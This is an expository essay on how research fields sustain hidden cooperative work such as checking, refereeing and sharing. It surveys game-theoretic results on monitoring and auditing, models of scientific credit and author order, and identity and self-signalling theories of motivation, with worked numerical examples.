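Large groups that do cooperate often watch their members closely. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. The federation monitors its members' sales and can impound their syrup, fine them and eventually have their farms seized.

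Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion using differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists devised to protect people whose records are in a database. A signal meets this standard if changing one person's action barely changes the probability of anything the signal might show, with two small numbers, *ε* and *γ*, limiting the change. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is *δ*, future payoffs can deter only deviations that gain a player at most *δ*(*ε* + *γ*)/(1 − *δ*). With a discount factor of 0.95, that is 19 × (*ε* + *γ*). If a field of *N* members publishes only a noisy estimate of the share who contribute, *ε* + *γ* shrinks almost in proportion to 1/*N*. The incentive to contribute shrinks with it, because a signal that protects each researcher's privacy this well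 gives her colleagues almost no way to hold her to account.

A field does not have to watch everyone all the time, however. Sugaya and Wolitzky's second theorem, which is close to a converse of the first, uses random auditing, where every player has the same independent chance each period of having her outcome made public. With payoffs in a bounded range, cooperation is possible when (1 − *δ*)*N* log *N*/*C* is close to zero. This condition differs from the first only by the factor log *N*, which is about 7 for a field of 1,000.

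The proof divides time into long blocks. During a block, each player builds up rewards and penalties from her own audits, and the group settles them by treating her better or worse in the next block. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Occasionally a player's luck is so extreme that the next block cannot settle her rewards or penalties, and cooperation breaks down for a while. With more players, this is more likely to happen to at least one of them, which is where log *N* comes from.

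### Why punishing the whole field fails

The threat that sustained the field of 100 when *δ* was only 0.19 was that a single failure would end the whole project, much like the threat facing Hume's two neighbours. Sugaya and Wolitzky's third theorem covers schemes like this, in which the players' future payoffs rise and fall together. It shows that such schemes cannot sustain cooperation in a large group unless 1/(1 − *δ*) is exponentially large in *N*, even if everybody's outcome is public.

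The most effective scheme of this type punishes everyone when the number of successful contributions falls below some threshold. If the threshold is close to the expected number, bad luck alone will often trigger the punishment. If it is much lower, one person's day of work will almost never determine whether the group is punished, so only an enormous penalty could deter her from keeping that day for herself.

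This quickly becomes a problem, as a numerical example using their approximation shows. Suppose contributions fail 10 per cent of the time, a researcher gains 1 by keeping the day, and the range of payoffs stays at 6 however large the field becomes.

| Researchers | Smallest group penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 42 |
| 2,500 | about 370 |
| 10,000 | about 8 million |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the worst available penalty is losing 6 a month forever, which is equivalent to losing 120 now. Collective punishment therefore cannot work with 2,500 researchers. With 1,000, it could deter people but would not be worthwhile, because each researcher would lose at least 4.3 a month on average to punishments triggered by bad luck, and full cooperation is worth only 4. With 100, each would lose about 1.1, so collective punishment might be worthwhile in a small field.

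Targeted penalties should therefore work much better than collective ones in large groups, even when information is scarce. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this a new prediction that someone should test.

### A few members who never contribute

All of these results assume that everyone is rational and expects the others to be. Ellison pointed out that a single "crazy" player who always cheated would ruin contagion. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves a similar result for large groups. Suppose each player has a small, independent chance of being a "bad apple" who cheats no matter what. If players cannot single one another out, cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes impossible as the group grows, however patient everyone is.

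The argument depends on a rational researcher being able to imitate the bad apples. If she does, the field looks just as it would if she were contributing and there were one more bad apple. In a large field nobody knows exactly how many there are. If there are 50 on average, one more changes the probability of any given range of totals by at most about 0.06. Her colleagues will therefore behave much as they would if she contributed, and she saves her day every month. Every other rational researcher can reason the same way. The argument would fail in a field where everyone knew the exact number of bad apples, but there are few such fields.

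Responding to each person individually doesn't always sustain cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) found in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that voluntary contributions to a public good collapse in a large group when some members never contribute, even if members can send money to those who do. Someone has to pay for these rewards, and a person who neither contributes nor pays always ends up better off than the average member. Cooperation becomes possible if the group can fine non-contributors, because a fine can leave them worse off than average. A research field can similarly penalise a free rider by denying her jobs, grants and invitations, provided it knows who she is.

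Being able to recognise people also helps less when news of their conduct has to spread from person to person. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that when players meet at random, cooperation fails if (1 − *δ*)√*N* is large, even if they can recognise each other. Here *δ* is the players' discount factor and *N* is the number of players.

### Smaller groups

The same paper suggests that communities can still sustain cooperation by splitting into smaller groups, although they lose some of the gains from dealing more widely. Suppose the 1,000 researchers form 40 groups of 25. Each group then needs only about 1.8 bits of information a month, little more than a yes-or-no answer about whether something went wrong. The 40 groups together still need 72 bits, but this information is easier to get because each group can see its own results.

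Small groups can sustain cooperation when members see the total output but not who contributed what. They can also do so when colleagues know about each other's contributions but cannot prove them, since colleagues who impose the penalty themselves don't need proof. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that the threat of exclusion is powerful where members can observe each other accurately. Wolitzky describes an experiment in Kampala with results consistent with this. People were as generous to strangers from other ethnic groups as to those from their own when recipients could not see who was giving, but when recipients could see, they gave substantially more within their own group, where they presumably had more reason to fear punishment later.

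A small group has little reason to enforce work that mostly benefits outsiders. If a day of checking is worth 0.05 days of work to each of 1,000 researchers, it is worth 50 days to the field but only 1.25 to a group of 25. In a group of fewer than 20, members would lose by making each other do it. A laboratory may therefore be good at getting its members to document shared code but bad at getting them to referee for journals. Small groups also don't help when nobody can judge the quality of the work or when its effects take years to appear.

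### Gossip

Gossip can carry what one person knows to people who were not there. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who can see and talk to only their neighbours in a network. A folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. Otherwise, one person could cut off part of the network from the truth. A subfield whose only link to the rest of its discipline is one senior professor fails this condition. In a network that meets it, news can travel by another route, and Benso constructs a system of messages that identifies a cheat even when somebody lies.

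Benso assumes that neighbours see each other's actions exactly. Gossip therefore works best for contributions that some colleagues have seen but cannot prove, like those of the postdoc who catches everyone's mistakes. It cannot reveal which anonymous referee was careless if nobody knew, unless colleagues can tell from someone's general character how she behaves when unobserved.

People also need a reason to report honestly. Wolitzky notes that when buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, sellers often posted their ratings right after buyers did, especially when both ratings were negative. This looked like retaliation, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers in return. A junior researcher who criticises a senior one faces a similar risk, and their field may not change its rules to prevent it.

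### Spot checks

Checking randomly chosen people can reveal individual acts that a total hides, and surprisingly few checks may be needed. Checking a random *k* of *n* people gives *ε* = 0 and *γ* = *k*/*n* in the formula of Pai and colleagues. In the field of 100, the best and worst payoffs differ by 5.9, and a researcher gains 0.95 by keeping the day. With a discount factor of 0.95, checking one researcher a month could deter a gain of up to 19 × 0.01 × 5.9, or about 1.12. That is just enough to deter her from keeping the day, but only if being caught moves her from the best possible payoff to the worst forever. If she lost only the 4 a month that cooperation brings, the field would have to check at least one person in 80 each month.

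These figures are minimums, and meeting them does not guarantee cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on auditing requires the chance of a check to be large compared with (1 − *δ*) log *N*, which is about 0.23 here, so it does not show that checks as rare as one in 100 would work. Checks may also weaken the motivation of people who would have contributed anyway.

Unlike gossip, a spot check can reveal hidden quality if the auditor can judge it. An editor could ask a second expert to check the same derivation, and then compare the two reports. The auditor's own diligence is also hard to observe, but a field can watch a few auditors far more closely than it can watch all its referees.

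Checks can also avoid long delays if they examine the work itself, such as each month's documentation in the month it is due, instead of waiting for the consequences. For someone whose monthly discount factor is 0.95, a penalty ten years away has only about 0.2 per cent of its face value. It would have to be about 450 to outweigh the 0.95 she gains by keeping her day, even if she were certain to be caught.

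Withholding dangerous details is harder to audit, because a chemist who leaves one out produces nothing to inspect. If she publishes it under her own name, her colleagues know whom to punish, though by then the recipe is public. Private rechecking produces no public evidence whether a biologist does it or skips it. An auditor could ask her for a log of the analyses she reran, but she could write a convincing log without rerunning anything.

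## Does scientific credit reward work that nobody sees?

Gossip and spot checks require somebody to find out what a researcher did, whereas credit gives a researcher who wants recognition a reason to show people her work. If all the work a field needs earned recognition, nobody would have to watch its researchers.

### Priority, authorship and citation

Scientists give credit for a result to whoever publishes it first. Under this priority rule, someone who publishes the same result even a week later gets no credit. Concern with being first is older than scientific journals. Heesen (2017) recounts in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that Galileo reported his observations of Saturn as an anagram in 1610, which staked his claim without helping his rivals.

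A paper's authors share the credit for it, and they gain more when others build on the result and cite it. *Credit History* (Gans and Murray, 2015) describes three choices for a scientist who has planned two connected projects. She can do both alone and publish them together, share the work and authorship with a collaborator, or publish the first and collect citations from whoever does the second. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of consecutive prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. He could have tried to lower that figure himself before publishing. By July others had lowered it to 5,414, many of them working together in public online, and each improvement made his result more important.

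Readers can see the names on a paper but not who did what. Gans and Murray mention a research team whose members all applied for fellowships that asked for their percentage share in each study. Their shares added up to 300 per cent. The Harvard psychologist Stephen Kosslyn tried to be more exact. Contributors to a paper from his laboratory could earn up to 1,000 points, and their scores decided who became an author and in what order. The points were spread across six phases of the work, with the most for the idea and the writing, and checking other people's work was not one of the phases.

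### The case that credit is enough

Merton, the sociologist who described the priority rule, used "communism" to mean the norm that scientific findings belong to the whole community. In surveys that Heesen cites, over 90 per cent of scientists recognise this norm. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2017 that credit alone cannot explain why they follow it, because a scientist who shares her progress before the final discovery helps her rivals more than herself. Everyone would do better if everyone shared, so scientists have reason to agree to a contract that enforces sharing. Without one, each would keep quiet, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma in the field of 100.

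Heesen disagrees, because scientists can often divide a big discovery into steps and publish each one. In his model, several scientists who care only about credit race to complete the same project, which has a fixed sequence of stages. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next. Anyone who publishes also claims the credit for earlier stages that nobody has published. The time each stage takes is random, and when two scientists race, each one's chance of finishing first is proportional to their speed.

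Suppose two equally fast laboratories, A and B, compete on a project with two equally hard stages, each worth 16 units of credit, and A finishes the first stage before B. If A publishes, it gets 16 units and has an even chance of winning the second stage, so it can expect 24 in total. If A keeps its result secret, it can work on the second stage while B is still on the first. A then has an even chance of finishing the second stage before B finishes the first, which would earn A all 32 units. Otherwise B publishes the first stage and gets the credit for it, and A has an even chance of winning the second, for an expected 8 units. A can therefore expect 20 units from secrecy, which is less than it can expect from publishing.

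If the second stage is three times as quick as the first, A's chance of finishing before B catches up rises to three in four. Secrecy is then worth 26, so A keeps quiet. In this example, secrecy is A's better choice when the second stage is more than twice as quick as the first and earns the same credit.

Heesen's general condition, which he calls Proportional Credit, is that for every scientist *i* and every stage *j* that comes before a stage *j*′,

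*c*<sub>*j*</sub>*λ*<sub>*ij*</sub> ≥ *c*<sub>*j*′</sub>*λ*<sub>*ij*′</sub>,

where *c* is the credit for a stage and *λ* is the speed at which the scientist works on it. In other words, nobody can expect to earn credit faster on a later stage than on an earlier one. Heesen proves that under this condition all the scientists publish every stage as soon as they complete it, and that no other pattern of behaviour is stable. This is true whether or not they know when a rival has secretly finished a stage. It is also true when some are faster than others. If one of two laboratories is three times as fast as the other and both publish, they expect 24 and 8. Secrecy would cost the fast one 0.75 and the slow one 2.25.

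Heesen shows that if scientists occasionally switch between sharing and not sharing, and keep the new strategy when it earns more credit, they end up sharing nearly all the time. They don't need to work out beforehand which strategy is better.

The weakest assumption is Proportional Credit. Heesen grants that scientists tend to reward a result for its social value rather than its difficulty, and that whoever completes the last step may get most of the credit. The model also assumes that somebody always completes the project, whereas Strevens allows for failure, and the risk of failure gives rivals a common interest in sharing. Heesen suggests testing the two explanations by looking at who complains most about secrecy. If scientists share because of a contract, it should be direct competitors, who have been treated unfairly. If they share for credit, direct competitors gain from a rival's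 secrecy, and the complaints should come from scientists on neighbouring projects who are waiting for the result.

### Work that leaves no public trace

Heesen's explanation applies only to results that are substantial enough to publish. Strevens objected that if scientists share only for credit, they will keep their raw data and the details of their methods to themselves. Heesen replies that scientists do share such material much less often, so there may be no norm of sharing it to explain. A field that wants more of this material shared should give credit for sharing it.

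This is reasonable advice about data, since a dataset can carry its author's name. It doesn't help a referee, who can't publish the fourth hour she spends on someone else's appendix. Credit makes matters worse for the chemist who leaves out a dangerous detail. The incentive that leads scientists to publish each step promptly also encourages her to publish the recipe, and if she holds it back, a rival may publish it and take the credit.

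Rechecking results slows a researcher in the race to publish first. Suppose one of the two equally fast laboratories rechecks every result before publishing, which makes each stage take 20 per cent longer on average. Its chance of finishing a stage first falls from 50 to about 45 per cent, and its expected credit for the whole project falls from 16 to about 14.5. If both laboratories rechecked, each would again expect 16 and their published results would be more reliable, but either could then gain by skipping the checks. A reputation for reliable results may make up for the loss, but only if errors are discovered soon enough to affect the careers of those who made them.

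### When credited work crowds out hidden work

Even a researcher who enjoys checking things has limited time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models how she divides it when only some of her tasks are rewarded. In the main version of the model, the burden of an extra hour depends only on the total hours she already works. If the reward for one task rises, she spends more time on it. Each further hour then becomes harder to spare, so she cuts back on the tasks whose rewards have not changed.

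Suppose a researcher has ten days to divide between hidden work and publishable work. The *t*-th day of hidden work brings her a satisfaction of 5 − *t*, so the first day brings 4 and the second 3. Each day of publishable work brings *w* in credit. She does hidden work as long as the next day of it is worth at least *w* to her.

| Credit for a publishable day (*w*) | Days of hidden work | Days of publishable work |
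|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

When *w* rises from 2 to 4, she cuts her hidden work from three days to one, although she cares about it as much as before. Her total payoff rises from 23 to 40. If she had kept working three days, it would have been 37.

Whether the field loses overall depends on how much the extra publications are worth. If a day of hidden work brings the field 5 units, as a day of checking does in the field of 100, it loses 10 units when researchers do two fewer days of hidden work. It gains overall only if each of the two extra days of publishable work brings it more than 5 units.

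In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even when some of the person's output is easy to measure. They point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. Only the second method can encourage hidden work, because it doesn't require anyone to see the work. If *w* fell from 4 back to 2, the researcher would return to three days.

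A research field would find this hard to arrange. Credit also gives scientists a reason to work and publish quickly, so cutting it could slow the field down. And one university can't lower *w* much by itself, because its postdocs will apply for jobs at other universities, which will still count their papers.

Holmström and Milgrom also show that an employer who can divide tasks between two people should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. This result may be more practical. A field could apply it by hiring statisticians or software engineers to check research, on salaries that don't depend on publications. They would have no papers of their own to take time away from checking. But a salary wouldn't make them check carefully, so the field would still depend on their satisfaction in doing it well.

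### How much work goes unseen?

Hidden work can't be counted directly, so the available figures come from asking people about it. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists about what their collaborators had contributed and received in return. The analysis covered 133 publications and classified the contributions of co-authors and of people thanked in acknowledgements. About half of the collaborations went unrewarded and so left no sign in the published record. About a third earned only an acknowledgement, and the remaining sixth or so had other outcomes, including authorship. The scientists could describe this help when Laudel asked, so they knew about colleagues' work that was hidden from hiring committees.

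Meluso, Casari and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, surveyed 142 people who work on open source software, recruited through Twitter between January and June 2022. At least a fifth of them worked on software for scientific research. The researchers asked how often two or more people, one other person, or nobody else knew about the tasks respondents had done over the past two years. They concluded that about two in three tasks were not fully visible, meaning that at most one other person knew about them. Respondents reported receiving credit for roughly half of their tasks.

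The two-in-three figure is less reliable than the finding about credit. Respondents answered three questions on a five-point scale from "never" to "always", rather than counting tasks, and the researchers converted the average answers into shares of a whole. Someone who answered "sometimes" to all three would be recorded as having exactly two-thirds of her work not fully visible. The order of the questions also affected the answers. People first asked about work that nobody else knew of reported more of it, and rated receiving credit about 30 per cent more important, than people who saw the questions in the opposite order. The recruitment posts advertised a survey about receiving credit, which may have attracted people with grievances, though only about one in five respondents said they were dissatisfied with how often they received credit.

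In their written answers, several respondents complained that GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, displayed contributors by their changes to the code and left out reviewing, translating and sorting bug reports. One contributor to the Linux operating system thought reviewing other people's code was harder than writing new code and deserved much more credit.

Neither study measures how much care people put into work that others know about, such as a referee's report.

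### Does the order of authors matter?

Some hidden work goes into papers that carry the researcher's name, and better rules for listing authors might reward more of it. Some fields list the person who contributed most first. Many biological sciences list the head of the laboratory last, and mathematicians and economists often list authors alphabetically. Handfield and Zollman (2025), in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, use two models to examine how such conventions arise and how they affect collaboration.

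In one model of how conventions for author order arise, a junior and a senior researcher each propose a rule before they start work, either listing the larger contributor first or always listing the junior first. The collaboration fails only if the junior insists on always coming first and the senior insists on ordering by contribution. Over time, researchers shift towards whichever proposal earns them more credit, and either rule can become established.

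People with more to lose from a failed collaboration adapt faster, and they do so by giving way. Seniors who run many projects at once may therefore end up accepting last place in the author list, which would fit the custom in laboratory sciences. Handfield and Zollman doubt that this explains alphabetical order, because people whose names come late in the alphabet don't systematically have more at stake than others.

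In their other model, the convention is fixed and two researchers decide whether to publish together. Suppose their separate contributions are worth 1 in total, and combining them in one paper raises the value to 1.1. In an alphabetical field where readers assume equal shares, each author gets 0.55. A researcher who did 60 per cent of the work would get 0.60 by publishing her part alone, so she refuses to collaborate. If the field instead lists the larger contributor first, and readers assume a split of 65 to 35, she gets about 0.72 and would collaborate. But her colleague, who did 40 per cent, now gets about 0.39 and would rather publish alone for 0.40. Both would agree to collaborate if they had actually split the work 65 to 35.

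Both kinds of rule therefore prevent some worthwhile collaborations. In most of the cases that Handfield and Zollman tried, ordering authors by contribution prevented fewer. They describe their approach as very preliminary, and their models cover only two-author collaborations and two rules.

Too much credit can also distort scientists' decisions about whether to collaborate. In Gans and Murray's model, scientists make the socially best choice between collaborating and working alone only when the shares of credit that readers give to the co-authors add up to exactly one. If each of two authors gets credit for two-thirds of a paper, scientists collaborate more than they should.

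In Handfield and Zollman's model of collaboration, both authors know exactly who contributed what, so a rule about author order can give readers some of that information. But if one author tests the code five times without her co-author knowing, no ordering will reflect that work.

### Can incentives replace virtue?

Philosophers of science have argued about whether scientists must care about the truth for science to succeed. David Hull, Philip Kitcher and Strevens have defended the "invisible hand" view that science succeeds because its institutions turn the pursuit of credit into knowledge. Scientists use and cite each other's results, so they have a selfish reason to check whether those results are sound. Strevens calls them "intellectual entrepreneurs", and nobody should expect them to be better people than anyone else.

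Uygun Tunc and Pritchard reply in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?* that this view was built on science's successes. They point to the credibility crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Scientists had been reporting only the results that looked best, and the credit system rewarded them for it. Citations did little to correct this, because studies that failed to replicate were cited about as often as those that succeeded. Heesen himself argued in 2018 that the credit system makes such problems inevitable by rewarding speed and impact.

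Uygun Tunc and Pritchard describe three kinds of scientist, using names from role-playing games. The "lawful good" scientist may choose her topic or even her profession to gain recognition, but credit doesn't affect how she chooses methods, handles errors or decides what to publish. The "chaotic good" scientist cares about both the truth and her career. She won't publish claims she thinks are false, but she uses whatever methods are standard and settles doubtful points in the way most likely to get her published. The "chaotic neutral" scientist wants only credit, and will cut corners or commit fraud when that gets her more of it.

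Where a field enforces reliable methods, the three behave similarly, which could explain why the invisible hand looked sufficient. They differ where standards are weak or nobody can check. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard give careful peer review as an example.

A defender of incentives could answer that the credibility crisis calls for better rules rather than more virtuous scientists. The philosopher K. Brad Wray offered a compromise in 2000, arguing that scientists who cared about knowledge had designed the institutions within which credit-seekers now do useful work. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard think the rules need continual repair because funding, technology and the size of research teams keep changing, and people keep finding new ways to exploit the rules. In their view, somebody has to make these repairs without expecting credit, so science needs a "significant proportion" of virtuous scientists.

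Their argument that incentives sometimes fail is convincing, but they don't say how large that proportion must be. They may also underestimate the rewards for reform, since exposing bad methods can make a career. Their case is much stronger for hidden work, because reformers can change what journals publish and what committees count, but no rule about credit can reward a check that nobody knows about. The enforced contract that Strevens proposed for sharing would not help either, because enforcing it requires knowing who broke it.

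In Uygun Tunc and Pritchard's terms, the researcher with ten days to spend is a chaotic good scientist. She values hidden work but does less of it when publishing is better rewarded. A lawful good scientist who thought her results needed three days of checking would spend three days checking them whether *w* was 2 or 4. When *w* is 4, this would leave her 3 units worse off by the example's payoffs, so those payoffs must omit something that matters to her.

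## How do identity-based motives change the decision?

Economists have proposed several motives that could make up for the credit a lawful good scientist loses by spending three days checking her results. These motives are hard for an observer to tell apart, because each can lead a researcher to give up a day for careful work.

### Four motives for the same act

Suppose a researcher spends her day checking a dataset that the whole field uses. She may care only about whether the dataset is clean, in which case she would be just as pleased if somebody else cleaned it.

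She may also get a warm glow from giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, modeled people who give for this feeling as well as for the result. Someone who cares only about the result has a utility of *U*(*x*, *G*), where *x* is her private spending and *G* is the total supply of the public good. An "impure altruist" has *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*), where *g* is her own gift, so it matters to her whether she or someone else gives. If a funder hires professional checkers, some volunteers will stop, but anyone whose glow is worth more than the 1 unit she gives up will carry on. Andreoni also found that moving income from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total supply. A field might likewise get more checking by shifting teaching duties away from the people who like to check.

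Or she may care about her social image, what others believe about her character. This motive depends on having, or at least expecting, an audience. It may explain why more of Bergstrom and colleagues' subjects volunteered immediately when the experimenters named those who paid.

Finally, she may value being a careful researcher. If she skimmed the dataset, she would think less of herself even if it turned out to be clean and nobody ever knew.

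Warm glow and identity are the easiest motives to confuse, since neither requires an audience. Suppose an editor emails her to ask for a review that would take the day, at a net loss to her of 0.95 before counting either motive. If reviewing gives her a glow worth 1, she accepts, ends up 0.05 better off and is glad of the email. If refusing would instead lower her self-respect by 1, she also accepts, because losing 0.95 is better than losing 1. But she would have preferred not to receive the email, and may leave the next one unopened. The motives also differ in how much reviewing they encourage. A second day brings more glow, though perhaps less than the first, whereas someone whose ideal is one day a month has already met it.

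### Categories, ideals and losses

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, brought a person's sense of self into the standard economic account of choice. In their model, people assign themselves and others to social categories, such as "woman" or "professional". Each category has prescriptions, which describe how its members should behave, and an ideal that a member can resemble more or less closely. A person *j* then has the utility

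*U*<sub>*j*</sub> = *U*<sub>*j*</sub>(*a*<sub>*j*</sub>, *a*<sub>−*j*</sub>, *I*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> stands for her own actions, *a*<sub>−*j*</sub> for everyone else's, and *I*<sub>*j*</sub> for her self-image. Her self-image depends on her categories, on how well she fits their ideals, and on whether she and others follow the prescriptions. She chooses whatever gives her the most utility, though she need not be aware of her reasons.

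Akerlof and Kranton say "prescription" instead of "norm" because many economists, including Kandori, use "norm" to mean a rule that people obey to avoid punishment. People follow a prescription mainly to maintain their self-image.

A small game in the paper shows how the two kinds of pressure combine. Suppose two colleagues see themselves as careful researchers, and one is tempted to skim a manuscript. Skimming would leave him 0.95 better off but reduce his self-image by *I*<sub>*s*</sub>. It would also bother his colleague, who feels that it diminishes the work they both do, and she could restore her self-image by making him suffer a loss of *L*.

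If *I*<sub>*s*</sub> is 0.6 and *L* is 0.5, he would lose 1.1 by skimming, so the prospect of her anger deters him, provided that retaliating is worth the trouble to her. But she can retaliate only if she finds out. If he reads the manuscript alone and anonymously, he loses only 0.6 by skimming, so he skims. Once *I*<sub>*s*</sub> reaches 0.95, he gains nothing by skimming, whether or not anyone sees.

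In a later paper about workplaces, Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, use a more specific formula:

*U* = ln *y* − *e* + *I*<sub>*c*</sub> − *t*<sub>*c*</sub> |*e*\*(*c*) − *e*|.

Here *y* is income, *e* is effort, and *I*<sub>*c*</sub> is what a person gains from belonging to category *c*. The last term is what she loses by putting in more or less effort than the category's ideal, *e*\*(*c*), and *t*<sub>*c*</sub> is the loss for each unit of difference.

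This could explain the lawful good scientist. Suppose her ideal is to spend three days out of ten on hidden work, and a publishable day brings 4 units of credit. Swapping her third hidden day for a publishable one would gain her 2 units, and swapping the second would gain her another 1. If she loses more than 2 units of self-image for each day she falls short of her ideal, she does all three hidden days. If she loses 1.5, she does two. If she loses less than 1, she does only one, the same as a scientist with no ideal.

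### Identity instead of monitoring and pay

Akerlof and Kranton begin their 2005 paper with new cadets at West Point, the United States military academy. On the first day, the cadets have their hair cut off and their clothes taken away, and they practise the same salute until they get it right. The academy aims to make them think of themselves above all as officers and feel bad when they fall short. Akerlof and Kranton call such a change in identity the ideal motivator where effort is hard to observe or reward, as in battle.

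Their model compares an insider, whose ideal is to work hard for the organisation, with an outsider, whose ideal is to do as little as possible. An outsider in a research field might see refereeing as unpaid labour for publishers and feel foolish when he does it well.

In the earlier example, the committee's prize is 10 percentage points more likely to go to someone who gives the day. For a researcher with no identity at stake, the prize had to be worth more than 9.5. An insider who would lose 0.6 in self-image by keeping the day needs another 0.35 in expected reward, so a prize of about 3.5 is enough. An outsider who would lose 0.6 by giving the day needs 1.55, so the prize has to be worth about 15.5. A smaller prize also exposes people to less risk, so the committee doesn't have to compensate them as much for bad luck. If the insider's loss is 0.95 or more, the committee doesn't need a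 prize or any information about her.

Identity doesn't always replace rewards. Akerlof and Kranton note that when people can choose among several levels of effort, an employer may want to offer committed workers larger rewards, because those workers respond by working even harder. They think this may help explain why Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer, has both unusually strong incentive pay and an unusually loyal workforce.

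Akerlof and Kranton's model implies that employers should rely on identity most where effort is hard to see, results are uncertain, workers dislike risk, and an identity is easy to instil. In research, effort is hard to see and results are uncertain. An identity may also be easy to instil, since graduate students choose their field, spend years among its members, and receive a title if they finish. Akerlof and Kranton quote a Harvard law student who felt that the school was turning him into somebody else.

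A laboratory that spends months teaching its students to referee carefully does all the work, while the benefits go to every journal they later review for. An army, by contrast, keeps most of the officers it trains for at least some years. Akerlof and Kranton describe a problem similar to the laboratory's in the labour market, where competitive firms invest too little in changing which jobs people think of as men's or women's, because other firms share the benefits. Training careful researchers is therefore partly a public good, and a laboratory may be tempted to leave it to others.

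### Whose ideal?

People can also identify with their immediate colleagues rather than with the organisation, and the group's ideal may fall short of what the organisation needs. In Akerlof and Kranton's second model, closely supervised workers become outsiders, whereas loosely supervised workers adopt their workgroup's ideal of moderate effort. An employer may accept moderate effort rather than pay the higher wages that resentful workers would require.

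The evidence comes mainly from close observation of particular workplaces. Two sociologists, Donald Roy and Michael Burawoy, worked years apart in the same Chicago machine shop, where pay depended partly on output. The operators took pride in "making out", which meant meeting the target for a job, but they also held back so that nobody earned more than 140 per cent of base pay, because they feared that higher earnings would bring in the men who timed the work and set the rates. They were unhappy both when they missed the target and when they produced too much, as the formula predicts.

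A 1954 study of a heavy machinery plant, where workers were assigned to groups almost at random, found that output varied little within close-knit groups but a lot between them. If researchers identify mainly with their laboratories, one might expect the same pattern, with everybody rechecking in some laboratories and nobody rechecking in others. Loyalty to a small group can also work against the larger one. After the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing boat in 2001, killing nine people, the crew were reluctant to reveal what had led to the collision. Members of a laboratory who find an error in a senior colleague's paper may be similarly reluctant to report it.

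These cases make the model plausible but are not a very strict test of it. Akerlof and Kranton describe Mike, a steelworker who hates his job, works hard for the money and occasionally puts a dent in the steel. They say he fits the model exactly, as an outsider whom pay has forced to act against his ideal. Committed employees who work hard fit it too. Without a separate measure of how people see themselves, it is hard to name behaviour that would count against the model. Akerlof and Kranton also concede that workers who follow a group's norms look just like selfish people cooperating in a repeated game, and they rely on the workers' own accounts to argue that identity is often the real cause. In research, the two explanations predict different behaviour in one setting, where colleagues can never trace work to the person who did it.

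### Learning about oneself from one's own actions

Akerlof and Kranton's researcher knows which category she belongs to, but many people are less certain of their own character. A referee who thinks of himself as careful may begin to doubt it after a few hasty reviews. If he values believing that he is careful, he has a reason to do the next one properly, a motive economists call self-signalling.

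Bodner and Prelec, who developed the idea from 1997, distinguish the rewards that a choice causes from the pleasure or pain of learning what it reveals about the person choosing. They quote two psychologists' observation that a dieter who goes to bed hungry may feel a sense of accomplishment because her hunger shows that she has kept to the diet.

In these models, the referee feels how much he cares when he decides, but he cannot recall the feeling later and has to judge himself by what he did. If he could recall it, he would have nothing to learn from his decision. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed a model along these lines in 2011, in which people remember their actions better than their reasons.

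Suppose a researcher is either a caring type, who gets a satisfaction of 0.5 from giving the day, or an indifferent type, who gets 0. Giving the day otherwise leaves him worse off by 0.95, so on these figures alone neither type would give it. Now let *λ* be the weight he puts on believing that he cares, so that he is better off by *λ* when he is certain that he cares than when he is certain that he doesn't. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he cares, he gets half of *λ*.

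If only the caring type gives the day, then giving it proves to him that he cares, and keeping it proves that he does not. The two types compare the following:

- The caring type gets 0.5 − 0.95 + *λ* by giving the day and 0 by keeping it, so he gives it if *λ* is above 0.45.
- The indifferent type gets −0.95 + *λ* by giving the day and 0 by keeping it, so he keeps it if *λ* is below 0.95.

So when *λ* is between 0.45 and 0.95, it is stable for the caring type to contribute and the indifferent type not to. For example, with a weight of 0.6, the caring type is 0.15 better off if he gives up his day.

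Other patterns can also be stable, including one in which neither type gives the day. Suppose he expects this and starts out thinking that he is equally likely to be either type. He then learns nothing from keeping the day and still believes there is an even chance that he cares. Giving it could at most raise that chance from a half to certainty, which is worth half of *λ*. That is too little to persuade even the caring type unless *λ* is above 0.9.

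| Weight on self-belief (*λ*) | Who gives the day, if he starts with an even chance of each type |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Neither type |
| 0.45 to 0.90 | Either the caring type alone, or neither type |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | The caring type alone |
| 0.95 to 1.90 | The caring type always, the indifferent type sometimes |
| Above 1.90 | Both types |

The table is based on the assumption that he would take an unexpected good deed as a sign that he cares and an unexpected lapse as a sign that he does not. It leaves out an unstable pattern that occurs for weights between 0.45 and 0.90, in which the caring type gives the day only some of the time.

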